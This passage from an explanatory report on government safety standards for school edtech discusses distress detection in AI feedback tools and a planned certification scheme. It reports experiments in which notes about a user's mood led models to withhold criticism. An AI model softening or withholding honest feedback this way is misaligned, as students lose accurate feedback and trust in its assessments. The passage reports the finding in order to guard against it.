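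Products for learners are expected to detect signs of distress, such as negative emotions in a student's writing, but this could make feedback less honest. In experiments by Li and colleagues, notes about a user's mood led models to withhold more criticism. A supplier would be wise to send such alerts to school staff and keep them out of the prompt that produces feedback.

The standards are guidance rather than law, but the government plans to check products more formally. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that ministers have announced a government-run certification scheme and may make participation a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) adds that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and management information systems, the databases where schools keep the labels.
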